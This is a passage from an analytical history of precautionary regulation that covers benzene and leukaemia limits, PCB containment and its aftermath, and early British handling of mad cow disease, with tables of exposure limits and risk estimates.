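Benzene is a clear liquid found naturally in petroleum. It dissolves rubber well, so manufacturers used it in glues, paints and printing, and refiners blended it into motor fuel. It evaporates quickly, and breathing the vapour can damage the bone marrow, where the body makes blood cells, and can cause leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. In 1976 US health officials called the evidence on leukaemia "conclusive", and the next year the government tried to cut the legal limit at work from 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm) to 1. The lower limit did not come until 1987. British officials had been slow to look for asbestos disease, whereas American regulators wanted to act on benzene but had to spend a decade arguing about how much proof they needed.

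### Warnings and limits before 1977

In 1897 Santesson, in Sweden, described nine women who worked with benzene cement. They were weak, anaemic and bleeding, and according to Mehlman's history, four of them died within one to four months of starting the work. LeNoir and Claude reported haemorrhages in a young French dry-cleaning worker the same year. The women had aplastic anaemia, in which the marrow stops making enough blood cells. A long delay between exposure and illness partly explains the slow response to asbestos, but not to benzene, because aplastic anaemia can appear within weeks.

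In *Benzene*, his chapter for the 2001 EEA volume, Infante writes in one place that the Swedish women in the 1897 cases made bicycle tyres and in another that they made raincoats. The discrepancy affects one of his criticisms. Helmer found 60 poisonings at a single Swedish raincoat factory in 1940 and 1941 and attributed them partly to managers and workers not knowing that benzene was toxic. Infante finds that incomprehensible because the 1897 cases came from the same small industry, which is true only if the women made raincoats.

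Elsewhere, the evidence of harm was clear. In 1926 Greenburg and colleagues surveyed 12 American plants and found abnormally low white blood cell counts in 32 per cent of the workers, at benzene levels of 90 ppm and above. In 1928 Delore and Borgomano published the first case of leukaemia linked to benzene, in a pharmaceutical worker. His company rotated workers out of the dangerous job every month, which shortened each worker's exposure but exposed more people. In 1939 two research groups reported a total of 89 poisonings and three leukaemias, including one poisoning at about 25 ppm and another at about 10 ppm. By then, several investigators had recommended replacing benzene with other solvents.

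In 1948 the oil industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), published its own review. Clinton (1948), in *API Toxicological Review Benzene*, accepted that there were reasonably well documented cases of leukaemia from long exposure. He also wrote that people generally considered zero the only absolutely safe concentration, because the body develops no tolerance and individuals differ widely in susceptibility. He then recommended a limit of "50 ppm or less".

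Those two statements need not conflict, because a working limit need not be absolutely safe, and 50 ppm was stricter than the 100 ppm that most American states allowed. Clinton's failure to mention any poisoning below 75 ppm is harder to defend, since he listed both 1939 papers in his bibliography.

American limits came down in steps:

| Year | Limit | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 100 ppm | American Standards Association |
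| 1947 | 50 ppm | ACGIH, a professional body for industrial hygiene |
| 1948 | 35 ppm | ACGIH |
| 1957 | 25 ppm | ACGIH |
| 1969 | 10 ppm | American National Standards Institute |
| 1971 | 10 ppm | US government, adopting the 1969 figure |
| 1978 | 1 ppm | US government; the courts struck it down |
| 1987 | 1 ppm | US government |

Infante says that bodies such as ACGIH usually chose limits that companies could easily meet, then reviewed the toxicity data without basing the limits on it. Castleman and Ziem investigated ACGIH's limits in 1988 and concluded that corporations had heavily influenced them.

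The limits were only part of the problem, since a stricter one would have done little for workers whose employers ignored those already in place. Clinics in Milan and Pavia treated more than 200 people with benzene blood disease between 1942 and 1965, including 34 with acute leukaemia, and most of them had been exposed to 200 to 500 ppm at work. Turkish shoemakers switched to benzene glue in 1961 because it was cheaper. They worked in 150 to 650 ppm and had an epidemic of aplastic anaemia and leukaemia by the 1970s. Infante argues that the precautionary principle has no bearing on benzene at work, because the danger was already known. Doctors published thousands of case reports, but the European Environment Agency notes that nobody collated them.

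### The Pliofilm study

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets legal limits for American workplaces under a 1970 law. Its research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), advised in 1974 that benzene might well cause leukaemia but that 10 ppm was low enough to prevent other blood diseases. By August 1976 NIOSH considered the link to leukaemia proven and wanted the lowest possible limit, although it still had no data on how the risk varied with dose. Two months later it proposed 1 ppm. This account comes from the leading Supreme Court opinion in the case that followed, *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (Stevens, 1980).

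*Leukæmia in Benzene Workers*, by Infante, Wagoner and colleagues (*The Lancet*, July 1977), reported the first study to follow a group of workers exposed mainly to benzene. The researchers identified 748 white men who had worked with it in the 1940s at two Ohio sites making Pliofilm, a rubber food wrap, and looked for deaths up to 1975. Seven had died of leukaemia, against 1.38 expected from national rates, which is about five times the normal risk. All seven had myelogenous or monocytic leukaemia, for which about 0.7 deaths were expected, so the risk for those types was roughly ten times normal. The researchers had traced only 75 per cent of the men and counted the others as alive, so the true excess was probably larger.

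It was far less clear how much benzene the men had breathed. Infante and colleagues wrote that levels had generally been below the limits recommended at the time, but in the early 1940s the recommended limit was 100 ppm. OSHA had received an interim report that exposures were mostly between zero and 15 ppm. According to Stevens, this was an error, and OSHA later conceded that the study did not show leukaemia below 25 ppm. So the Pliofilm results were very good evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, but weak evidence about the risk at 10 ppm.

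One other study did cover low levels. Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 of its workers, against 0.2 expected, and the three men had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. Despite this large excess, the Dow researchers declined to treat the deaths as proof, because the men had probably handled other suspect chemicals and workers with much higher benzene exposure had no leukaemia deaths.

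### From emergency limit to Supreme Court

OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, to take effect on 21 May 1977. The API challenged it, and a federal appeals court blocked it on 19 May. OSHA gave up on the emergency limit, proposed a nearly identical permanent rule, held hearings from July, and issued the final rule on 10 February 1978. The appeals court struck that down too, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision on 2 July 1980.

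The weak point in OSHA's case was its general policy on carcinogens. If a substance caused cancer, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage without ruin. OSHA asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous, because under this policy evidence about 10 ppm would not have changed the limit.

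Five justices voted against the rule and four for it. Stevens held that the 1970 law requires "safe" workplaces, not risk-free ones, since people accept some risk whenever they drive a car. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk of serious harm and that a change would reduce it. The burden of proof was on OSHA, which had to show that such a risk at 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not".

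He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might be. (Infante misquotes the first figure as one in a million.) OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that sets out the burden of proof and these examples. Lewis Powell, who joined most of the rest, thought OSHA could sometimes find a significant risk without putting a number on it, but also wanted costs to bear a reasonable relation to benefits. William Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how far to trade lives against costs. The Court did not decide whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits until the 1981 cotton dust case,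 when it upheld limits that OSHA had set without doing so.

### Was the Court asking for too much?

The main argument for the Court's demand is that OSHA's policy would have required the lowest feasible limit for thousands of known or suspected workplace carcinogens, however small the risk. Powell added that this could make workers less safe overall, because money spent on tiny risks is not available for large ones. Stevens also pointed out that OSHA did not follow its own logic when it required no medical checks below 0.5 ppm, mainly because the benefit would not justify the cost.

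OSHA expected the rule to require $266 million in equipment, around $200 million in first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that, while reducing benzene exposure for only 35,000 workers. The expected initial cost per worker was $1,390 in rubber manufacturing, where most of them worked, and $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene.

Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, replied that OSHA had done what the law required, which was to ensure, as far as feasible, that no employee would suffer serious harm over a working life. OSHA had found that benzene was dangerous even at 1 ppm, that nobody had shown any level to be safe, and that the number of lives at stake might be large or small but nobody could calculate it. If an agency must show that a risk is probably significant when scientists cannot measure it, it cannot act, and workers bear the consequences of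 the uncertainty.

Marshall seems right about hazards with poor data. The "more likely than not" test sets the threshold at about 50 per cent, which makes sense if a needless rule is as bad as a missed hazard. Few people would consider unnecessary spending on ventilation as bad as preventable leukaemia deaths, at least where the cost per worker is modest. Agencies may use cautious assumptions, which softens the test, but this doesn't help an agency that has no dose data to apply them to.

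For benzene itself, I think OSHA shares the blame, because it said the calculation was impossible when it could have attempted it. An industry witness had already made one from the published studies, and concluded that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected his figure without offering its own. When it later did the analysis, it estimated that even at 1 ppm, about 10 workers in 1,000 would die of leukaemia caused by a working lifetime of exposure. That is ten times the one in a thousand that OSHA came to treat as significant, so the risk at the old, higher limit would presumably have been well above what the Court required.

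### The missing animal evidence

At the 1977 hearings, Olson argued that benzene could not cause leukaemia in workers because nobody had shown that it caused cancer in laboratory animals. But scientists use animal tests mainly to predict what a substance will do to people, and researchers already had evidence from people in the leukaemia cases from Italy, France and Turkey and the results from the Pliofilm workers.

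A negative animal test is only weak evidence against human evidence this strong. Suppose the human evidence makes it 95 per cent likely that a chemical causes leukaemia, and that animal tests miss half of all human carcinogens but correctly clear nine in ten harmless chemicals. A negative animal test would lower the probability only to about 91 per cent. If nobody has done a good test, the lack of animal evidence should not lower the probability at all, because it would be missing whether or not the chemical was harmful.

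Maltoni and Scarnato reported cancer in animals given benzene in 1979, and a US government testing programme reported the same in 1986. Infante calls the original argument "clearly fictitious". It's fairer to call it very weak, because rats and people do sometimes respond differently, but it had no force after the later findings.

Industry consultants also argued that the Pliofilm deaths were a random cluster, which will turn up somewhere if one looks at enough groups. Such clusters do occur, especially when investigators pick a group because people in it are ill. But Infante and colleagues had defined their group by job, without knowing who had died, and chance alone would produce such an excess less than twice in a thousand times. Doctors had also been reporting leukaemia in benzene workers for fifty years, so there was no need to explain the deaths by chance.

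### Paralysis by analysis

After 1980 the argument shifted to the size of the risk. OSHA now needed an estimate of deaths at each level of exposure, which depended on what the Pliofilm workers had breathed in the 1940s. For some periods there were no measurements, so each side offered its own reconstruction, and nobody could check them. They also disagreed about which mathematical model to use to extend the results to lower doses. In 1986, when the steelworkers' union was in court with the Department of Labor, the D.C. Circuit began its opinion in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* by calling it undisputed that benzene poses significant health risks. OSHA issued the new 1 ppm rule in September 1987.

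The European Environment Agency calls this problem "paralysis by analysis", and the last of its twelve lessons is to avoid it by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern. Infante thinks the Court's judgment made the problem permanently worse. He says OSHA now has to respond to every proposed mechanism by which a chemical might cause cancer and every dispute over whether mice, rats or hamsters are the best guide to human risk, which adds years to each rule. Infante has a strong view and was involved himself, since he led the Pliofilm study and worked at OSHA, but the seven years between the judgment and the rule support him.

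A good estimate could, in principle, have shown that 1 ppm was too strict or not strict enough. But the 1987 debate ended with the same limit that OSHA had chosen in 1977, which was based on what industry could afford. Nobody had learned enough in those ten years to change the number, and workers had meanwhile gone on breathing benzene under the older, looser limit.

### What the delay cost

Infante and a colleague, DiStasio, calculated in 1988 that the ten-year delay would eventually cause 198 extra deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They applied OSHA's estimate of risk per unit of exposure to the extra benzene that American workers breathed during the delay. They left out other blood diseases because there were no data relating those to dose.

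The total of 275 is a projection from a model, so it is only as good as OSHA's estimate of risk. Other estimates for a working lifetime at the 1 ppm limit differ enormously:

| Estimate | Extra deaths per 1,000 workers | Diseases counted |
|---|---|---|
| Crump, 1994 | 0.02 to 5.1 | Acute myelogenous and monocytic leukaemia |
| OSHA, 1987 | 10 | Leukaemia |
| Infante, 1997 | 54 | Leukaemia and lymphoma |

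If deaths were proportional to these figures, the delay would have caused between zero and about 100 leukaemia deaths by Crump's estimates, and about 1,000 deaths from leukaemia and lymphoma by Infante's. This calculation is crude, because the models differ in how quickly risk falls with dose and in what they count. Infante also objects that the later Pliofilm analyses started the follow-up before 1950, although the company had removed the records of some workers who died in those years. Leaving out those deaths would make benzene look less dangerous.

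Whether the rule was worth its cost depended almost entirely on a risk estimate that nobody could verify. By OSHA's 1978 figures, ten years of the rule would have cost about $770 million. If it saved 275 lives, that is about $2.8 million per life. If it saved only three or four, as the industry witness estimated, that is more than $200 million per life.

### Harm below the new limit

In the 1990s the US National Cancer Institute and the Chinese Academy of Preventive Medicine studied Chinese benzene workers. Hayes and colleagues found a raised risk of blood cancers in a group that had breathed a steady average of 1.2 ppm for five and a half years. That adds up to 6.7 ppm-years (concentration multiplied by years of exposure), while the American limit allows 45 ppm-years over a career.

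Industry consultants disputed both the diagnoses and the exposure figures. One of them, Wong, had concluded in 1995 that benzene causes only acute myelogenous leukaemia, and only above 370 to 530 ppm-years. On that view, the old limit of 10 ppm would have been safe for at least 37 years of work. But Infante points out that in 1987 Wong had reported leukaemia deaths rising with exposure among workers whose totals ranged from under 15 to over 60 ppm-years, and that none of those deaths was from the acute myelogenous type.

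In 2001 Infante thought the 1 ppm limit was inadequate, though most American workplaces could already keep to 0.2 or 0.3 ppm. He was more worried about petrol, which then averaged about 1.5 per cent benzene in the United States. Mechanics were still cleaning parts with it, and he wanted cancer warnings on the pumps. The 1978 rule would not have covered the more than 795,000 people who worked at American petrol stations. The European Union limits the benzene content of petrol to 1 per cent, according to *Benzene* (2023), a data sheet from Spain's workplace safety institute, INSST.

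## PCBs: assumed containment and contamination that outlasted the ban

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are synthetic chemicals made of two linked carbon rings with chlorine atoms attached. Chemists first made them in 1881, and mass production began in 1929. PCBs insulate well, withstand high temperatures and do not easily burn, so electrical engineers used them to make transformers and capacitors (devices that store electric charge) smaller and less likely to catch fire. Manufacturers also put PCBs in paint, sealants, plastics, adhesives and carbonless copy paper.

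People went on taking in PCBs for decades after their production was banned, including people born after production stopped. With asbestos, by contrast, most new cases of disease after a ban are among people who breathed the dust before it. One reason PCB exposure continued is that governments first restricted paints and other uses that obviously spread the chemicals, while allowing "closed" equipment on the assumption that its contents would stay inside.

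### Warnings from factories, eagles and rice oil

*PCBs and the precautionary principle*, Koppe and Keys's chapter in the 2001 EEA volume, starts its chronology in 1899, when doctors identified chloracne, a painful and disfiguring skin disease, in workers who handled chlorinated organic chemicals. This seems too early to count as a warning about PCBs, since their mass production began only thirty years later. At most, the finding gave manufacturers a reason to check related chemicals for the same effect.

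In 1936 several workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York developed chloracne after handling PCBs and related chemicals called chlorinated naphthalenes. Three workers died, and autopsies on two showed severe liver damage. The company asked Cecil Drinker, a Harvard researcher, to investigate, and his test rats suffered severe liver damage too. He presented the results at a 1937 meeting attended by Monsanto (the American producer of PCBs), General Electric, the US Public Health Service and health officials from two states. Halowax's president ended the meeting by stressing the need to avoid "mob hysteria" among the workers.

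Government officials were present and Drinker published his results the same year, so Koppe and Keys are only partly right that this information stayed largely within the industry. They also argue that precaution in the 1930s would have prevented the contamination that followed, but the evidence then was about heavy exposure in factories, and the workers had handled two kinds of chemical. A cautious official would probably have demanded better ventilation, and could still have approved PCBs in sealants and paint.

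The argument for wider action is much stronger from the late 1960s. In 1966, while studying the pesticide DDT in Sweden, Søren Jensen found unknown compounds in the muscle of white-tailed sea eagles. The eagles had much higher concentrations than fish from the same areas, which suggested that the compounds built up in living tissue. The compounds also survived boiling in concentrated sulphuric acid. Koppe and Keys say that Jensen needed two more years to show that they were PCBs, although he had already named PCBs in a short note in *New Scientist* in 1966. He published detailed results from the Baltic Sea in 1969. According to *PCBs*, a UNC Libraries exhibit, he also found PCBs in his family's hair and in museum feathers from 1944. If so, they had been in wildlife for at least 22 years before anyone noticed.

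Baltic seals were also having fewer pups, and by the 1970s nearly 80 per cent of the females were infertile. Researchers found that damage to the uterus correlated with pollutants, particularly PCBs. The seals also carried a lot of DDT, so the correlation was good reason for concern but not proof that PCBs were the cause.

The first well-publicised evidence that PCBs harm people came from Japan in 1968, when about 1,800 people ate rice oil containing PCBs that had apparently leaked from a heating pipe in the factory. The victims of the illness, which became known as Yusho, had acne-like pustules all over their bodies, swollen joints and severe headaches, and about half had a persistent cough. Two of the 11 babies born to women who had eaten the oil while pregnant were stillborn, and the surviving children grew slowly and had low IQs. UNC Libraries report that more than 500 people were killed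 or severely affected, a figure that may leave out milder cases.

Scientists argued about whether Yusho was caused by the PCBs themselves or by compounds that form when PCBs are heated, such as the highly toxic dibenzofurans. The answer mattered for toxicology, but less for deciding whether to allow the equipment, which heated PCBs by design.

### What Monsanto said in public and in private

When newspapers began to report PCBs in the environment, Monsanto distributed a statement denying that the chemicals were "highly toxic". The company said the source of the residues in marine life was not yet known, and that confirming or denying the scientists' conclusions would take extensive research around the world.

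In 1969 Monsanto's internal "Pollution abatement plan" described PCB pollution across all of the United States and Canada and parts of Europe, and predicted that it would "surely" extend to Asia and Latin America. The plan ruled out ending production because this would cause "profits to cease and liability to soar".

Koppe and Keys take both documents from a 1998 article by Francis, *Conspiracy of silence*. They list a web page with the companies' responses to that article but do not discuss them, so in their chapter Monsanto's only defence is its original public statement. They date the statement only to the late 1960s, and Monsanto may therefore have issued it before writing the plan. In the passages they quote from the plan, Monsanto concedes that PCBs had spread, but not that they were highly toxic. Its public claim that the source was unknown is harder to defend, because PCBs are synthetic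 and the residues must have come from somebody's products, even if it was unclear which ones.

In 1971 Monsanto voluntarily stopped selling most mixtures with 60 per cent or more chlorine by weight, because scientists then thought that PCBs with less chlorine were less toxic. This was too simple, because the effects of the 209 possible PCB molecules also depend on where the chlorine atoms sit. Some of the flatter molecules act like dioxins, a highly toxic group of chemicals, while many of the twisted ones affect the body in other ways. Monsanto's change was reasonable given the science of the day, but it kept PCBs on the market.

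### What counted as a closed use

Sweden banned open uses such as sealants, paints and plastics in 1972. Japan banned production the same year, according to India Environment Portal's *Taxing Solutions* (1997). In February 1973 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy industrial countries, adopted the first international controls. They defined a closed system as one from which people could recover the PCBs, and set different rules for different uses:

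| Use | OECD's assessment | Rule in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and large capacitors | Large, sealed, long-lived units with enough PCBs to be worth recycling | Allowed |
| Small capacitors, for example in household appliances | Sealed, but almost impossible to recover | Allowed, while countries worked towards ending the use |
| Heat-transfer fluids | Leaks impossible to rule out completely | Allowed, except in plants processing food, drugs, animal feed or veterinary products |
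| Hydraulic fluids | Small amounts, difficult to collect | Allowed only in mining equipment |
| Paints, inks, copying paper, adhesives and sealants | Impossible to recover | Not allowed |

Even the allowed uses were supposed to continue only where fire safety outweighed environmental protection and controls were sufficient. Fire safety was a serious concern, especially in mines and power equipment, and in 1973 some of these uses had no good replacement for PCBs.

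The OECD's officials understood that sealing PCBs inside equipment did not necessarily keep them under control. They doubted that a warning label would stop people from throwing away appliances with small capacitors, and thought that collecting them would probably be too expensive. They allowed this use of PCBs anyway, while noting that Japan had already ended it.

The weaker assumption was that the equipment they called "truly controllable" would contain its PCBs. A transformer can hold PCBs safely for decades and still release them if its last owner lets it rust or dumps the oil. Containment therefore depended on what many owners did long after the decision to allow the use. The OECD told member countries to arrange collection and destruction, but Koppe and Keys say that by the late 1970s no government had acted on existing equipment or contaminated sites. As with the "controlled use" of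 asbestos, which the WTO's Appellate Body doubted, rules that looked adequate could fail in practice.

The US Congress made a similar distinction in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A section devoted to PCBs first limited them to "totally enclosed" uses and later prohibited their manufacture. Production ended in Britain in 1978 and in the United States in 1979, but large-scale production continued in some eastern European countries until the mid-1980s.

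### PCBs in food again

In 1979 rice oil contaminated with PCBs poisoned about 2,000 people in Taiwan, an episode known as Yucheng. The OECD had excluded PCB heat-transfer fluids from food plants six years earlier, but its decision did not apply to Taiwan, which was not a member. Researchers who followed the poisoned mothers' children found that a quarter died of respiratory infections before the age of four, and that the survivors still had deformed nails and chronic ear infections at eight.

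In January 1999 Belgian chickens ate feed made with animal fat that contained between 8 and 50 litres of PCBs and dibenzofurans. Investigators strongly suspected that somebody had illegally disposed of oil from old transformers, but they did not prove it. The contamination came to light because it was heavy enough to make chicks swell with fluid, and lower levels might well have gone unnoticed.

Koppe and Keys report 958 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of dioxin equivalent per gram of chicken fat. The World Health Organization's guideline for tolerable daily intake was 1 to 4 picograms per kilogram of body weight, or 60 to 240 picograms for a person weighing 60 kilograms. One gram of this fat therefore contained about 4 to 16 days' tolerable intake for that person.

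Belgian toxicologists argued that this isolated episode was very unlikely to have harmed the general population. The guideline is about intake over a long period, so a short excess is less alarming than the comparison makes it seem. Koppe and Keys reply that Dutch studies had found effects on unborn children at ordinary background levels, and that Belgians had similar levels. Their objection is sound for pregnant women, because a short exposure can matter more at a particular stage of development, but it doesn't show that the chickens did measurable harm.

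### Why exposure continued after production stopped

PCBs dissolve in fat and break down very slowly, so an animal that eats contaminated food keeps much of the PCB from each meal. Its predator then takes in what the animal has stored, and the concentration rises from prey to predator, a process called biomagnification.

Suppose a country stops producing PCBs when its equipment contains 1,000 tonnes and another 200 tonnes are in a nearby sea. Every ten years, 40 per cent of the PCBs in equipment escape into the sea, while 40 per cent of those already there break down or become buried. Plankton in the sea contain 0.01 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram. If the concentration rises tenfold at each step, small fish contain 0.1, large fish 1 and the eagles that eat them 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how the delay works:

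| Years after production stops | Tonnes in equipment | Tonnes in the sea | Milligrams per kilogram in eagles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 10 | 600 | 520 | 26 |
| 20 | 360 | 552 | 28 |
| 30 | 216 | 475 | 24 |
| 40 | 130 | 372 | 19 |
| 50 | 78 | 275 | 14 |
| 60 | 47 | 196 | 10 |

The eagles' exposure nearly triples after production stops and takes about 60 years to return to its level on the day of the ban. If owners had safely destroyed all the equipment at the start, the eagles' level would have fallen to 6 after ten years and 3.6 after twenty. A production ban stops the total amount of PCBs from growing, but exposure over the next few decades depends mostly on what happens to the PCBs that already exist.

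The ban on open uses of PCBs reduced a large source of pollution, and India Environment Portal reports that levels in human tissue fell in several countries between the 1970s and 1980s. But in 1987 the OECD concluded that controls had not produced a "clear and consistent downward trend" in the environment. It recommended ending the manufacture and sale of PCBs by 1989 and retiring existing equipment that contained them faster.

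Food chains also change the mixture, because animals retain some PCB molecules more than others. Mink fed contaminated fish from the Great Lakes suffered about as much liver and reproductive damage as mink fed three times as much PCB from a commercial mixture. Tests of the commercial mixture could therefore underestimate the danger of the PCBs that people and animals later ate.

Koppe and Keys cite several studies of children exposed before birth. In one American study, 11-year-olds with higher exposure had lower IQ scores and were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. A Dutch study of 400 mothers and infants linked PCBs to reduced attention at age three and a half, although a neurological effect seen at 18 months had disappeared by then. Studies like these can't rule out every other difference between families as a cause, but their findings are consistent with the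 more severe effects in the Japanese and Taiwanese children. Koppe and Keys also suggest that PCBs could account for a substantial part of children's behavioural problems and respiratory diseases in general, but the evidence in their chapter does not support a claim that large.

### Slow reversibility as a warning sign

PCBs were useful in transformers because they were durable, but this also made them hard to remove from the sea. Chemists could have foreseen this from the start, which is why the European Environment Agency treats slow reversibility as a warning sign in itself, even before anyone has identified a particular harm.

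The earlier arithmetic for closing a suspect pump supports this, because the probability needed to justify action falls as the harm from a missed hazard grows. Slow reversibility increases that harm without making the hazard more likely. Suppose that acting needlessly is as bad as one year of the harm. If the harm would stop a year after people discovered it, officials should act when the probability of a hazard is above 50 per cent. If it would continue at the same rate for 60 years, the threshold falls to 1 in 61, or less than 2 per cent.

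Many harmless and useful materials, such as glass, also last for a very long time, so the European Environment Agency considers persistence together with other properties, especially a tendency to spread and to build up in living things. This warning sign can justify restrictions short of a complete ban. For PCBs, it would have been a good reason to refuse uses such as paint and copy paper from the beginning, and to allow their use in transformers only with a record of where each transformer was and a plan for destroying its contents. This would have kept much of the fire-safety benefit.

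The US Congress did not apply this lesson to chemicals generally. The 1976 Act singled out PCBs but, according to Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*, presumed without testing that some 65,000 other chemicals already on the market were safe. They included PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in non-stick coatings, which an estimated 97 per cent of Americans now have in their blood. The essay argues for much greater caution before companies release persistent chemicals widely. It also claims that many or even most potentially harmful agents prove worse than people first suspected. PCBs and PFAS can't establish this, since people cite them precisely because they turned out badly.

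### The 2025 and 2028 targets

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants that took effect in 2004, gave countries until 2025 to stop using PCBs in equipment and until 2028 to manage the remaining waste safely. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

The 2025 target does not require countries to remove all PCB equipment. In a presentation on PCB action plans, Weber (2025) quotes the treaty as requiring countries to make "determined efforts" to find and remove equipment with more than 5 litres of fluid and more than 0.05 per cent PCBs. For fluid with lower concentrations, down to 0.005 per cent, they need only "endeavour" to do so. The 5-litre threshold leaves out the small capacitors in household appliances, which the OECD had considered almost impossible to recover in 1973.

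*PCB pollution* (James, 2022), an article in Environmental Health News, reports that researchers found only 13 per cent of the treaty's 185 parties had achieved the 2028 goal and at most 30 per cent were on track. It also reports that more than 10 million tons of PCB materials still needed managing. This is several times the total amount of PCBs ever produced, presumably because it includes contaminated oil and equipment.

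The Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination* estimates total production at 1.05 to 1.51 million tonnes and puts the PCB waste that countries had reported disposing of by 2020 at about 581,000 tonnes. That waste probably includes oil and equipment containing only small amounts of PCBs, so the figures don't show that countries had disposed of 40 or 50 per cent of all PCBs. The Stockholm Convention (2023) evaluation found that the treaty still lacked a procedure for dealing with countries that did not comply.

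In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that both PCB goals seemed "out of reach". It cited the UN Environment Programme's estimate that only 30 per cent of countries were on track, which researchers had given as the upper limit three years earlier. It also reported that concentrations of many persistent pollutants were stable or falling worldwide. At their 2025 meeting, held in the year the first goal fell due, the treaty's members welcomed a strategy for meeting both goals. They review progress on PCBs every four years, most recently in 2023, so the next review should come in 2027, a year before the second deadline.

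## Mad cow disease: official reassurance without evidence

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It belongs to the same family as scrapie, which has long been common in British sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which affects people. None of these diseases has a treatment. Cattle caught BSE from feed that contained the processed remains of other animals, including cattle. People then developed a new disease, variant CJD (vCJD), most probably from eating contaminated beef products.

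Companies made many of the claims that asbestos and PCBs were safe, which the evidence at the time did not support. With BSE, such claims came mainly from the British government, whose ministers told the public for years that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 they announced that ten young people had contracted vCJD, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, and that BSE was the probable cause.

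### Rendering and scrapie before 1986

Rendering plants turn slaughterhouse waste into fat and protein meal, and farmers had used the meal as animal feed since at least the early twentieth century. The practice carried a known risk of recycling and multiplying infections. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended minimum processing standards because of this risk, according to *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter in the 2001 EEA volume. The Labour government lost that year's election before it could act. Its Conservative successor withdrew the proposed rules as unnecessary and too restrictive, and left the industry to decide how to run its equipment.

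Nobody knows how much difference the standards would have made. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that changes in rendering methods did not cause BSE, a finding the agriculture minister confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, *BSE Inquiry Report*, 2000). Stricter processing might still have destroyed some of the infectious agent, so the finding doesn't entirely clear the 1979 decision. The government introduced minimum standards after 1996.

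In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided that sheep and goats with scrapie, or exposed to it, should not go into human or animal food. The department wanted to protect other flocks, but it was also worried about a possible link between scrapie and CJD. British officials had the same evidence but took no similar precaution.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that a restriction of this kind would have been fairly cheap and might have prevented the BSE epidemic if cattle originally caught the disease from sheep. Phillips thought BSE more likely began as a new mutation in cattle, or possibly in sheep, in the early 1970s. If it began in cattle, keeping scrapie out of feed would not have stopped it. There was also no evidence that anyone had caught CJD by eating sheep, so the American concern about human health may have been a false alarm. The restriction was still a sensible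 precaution because it cost so little.

### Seventeen months inside the ministry

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) acknowledged the first cases of BSE in November 1986. Its vets recognised at once that the disease might spread to people, but thought the probability acceptably small. In December the ministry told staff at its Central Veterinary Laboratory not to discuss BSE with outsiders, and in the first half of 1987 it restricted information even within the State Veterinary Service. Most researchers, doctors and officials in other departments did not hear about the disease until early 1988.

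MAFF was responsible for both promoting farming and the food industry and protecting consumers from unsafe food. Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2005) trace how it became oriented towards producers. Any sign of concern about BSE threatened beef sales. The Chief Veterinary Officer advised his minister against restrictions, and warned that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands" for drastic action and make other countries reject British cattle. Officials also decided against making farmers report cases, partly because the public might conclude that meat or milk was dangerous. As a result, the ministry had no reliable count of sick animals.

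About 1,200 visibly sick cattle were recorded in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and most of them went into human food. Paying farmers to destroy these animals would have cost about £1.5 million at most. In February 1988 senior officials recommended doing so, and argued privately that the government would be blamed if BSE later turned out to infect people. The minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary explained that he wanted to know where the offsetting savings would come from and thought the measure would hurt exports. MacGregor was also reluctant to accept an argument for compensation that the government had been rejecting from sugar beet growers.

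The Chief Medical Officer, the government's senior doctor, learned about BSE in March 1988, about 17 months after MAFF did. MAFF told him only because ministers needed his support for leaving sick cattle in the food supply. He insisted on an expert committee, which Sir Richard Southwood chaired. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the committee told the government to take sick cattle out of food and feed and to compensate farmers.

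This episode is an example of institutional ignorance, because the people responsible for human health did not know what MAFF knew. The committee took one day to reach a conclusion that MAFF had resisted for over a year, so if MAFF had told health officials earlier, many hundreds of sick animals would probably not have been eaten.

MAFF also announced on 20 June that it would ban feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to such animals. It still let farmers feed the same meal to pigs and poultry, the rendering industry's main market. Feed for different animals got mixed up for about the next six years, which greatly prolonged the epidemic. Exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community rose from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989, and Britain refused the European Commission's request to stop them.

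### "Perfectly safe"

Officials argued that beef was safe to eat because BSE was just scrapie in cattle, and scrapie had never been known to harm people. This was a reasonable hypothesis in 1987, but it also depended on BSE having come from sheep and still being harmless to people after moving into cattle. Experiments had already indicated that nobody could predict which animals a strain of scrapie would infect once it had jumped to a new species. From 1990, domestic cats began to catch BSE from food. Cats don't get scrapie, so this was strong evidence that the two diseases behaved differently.

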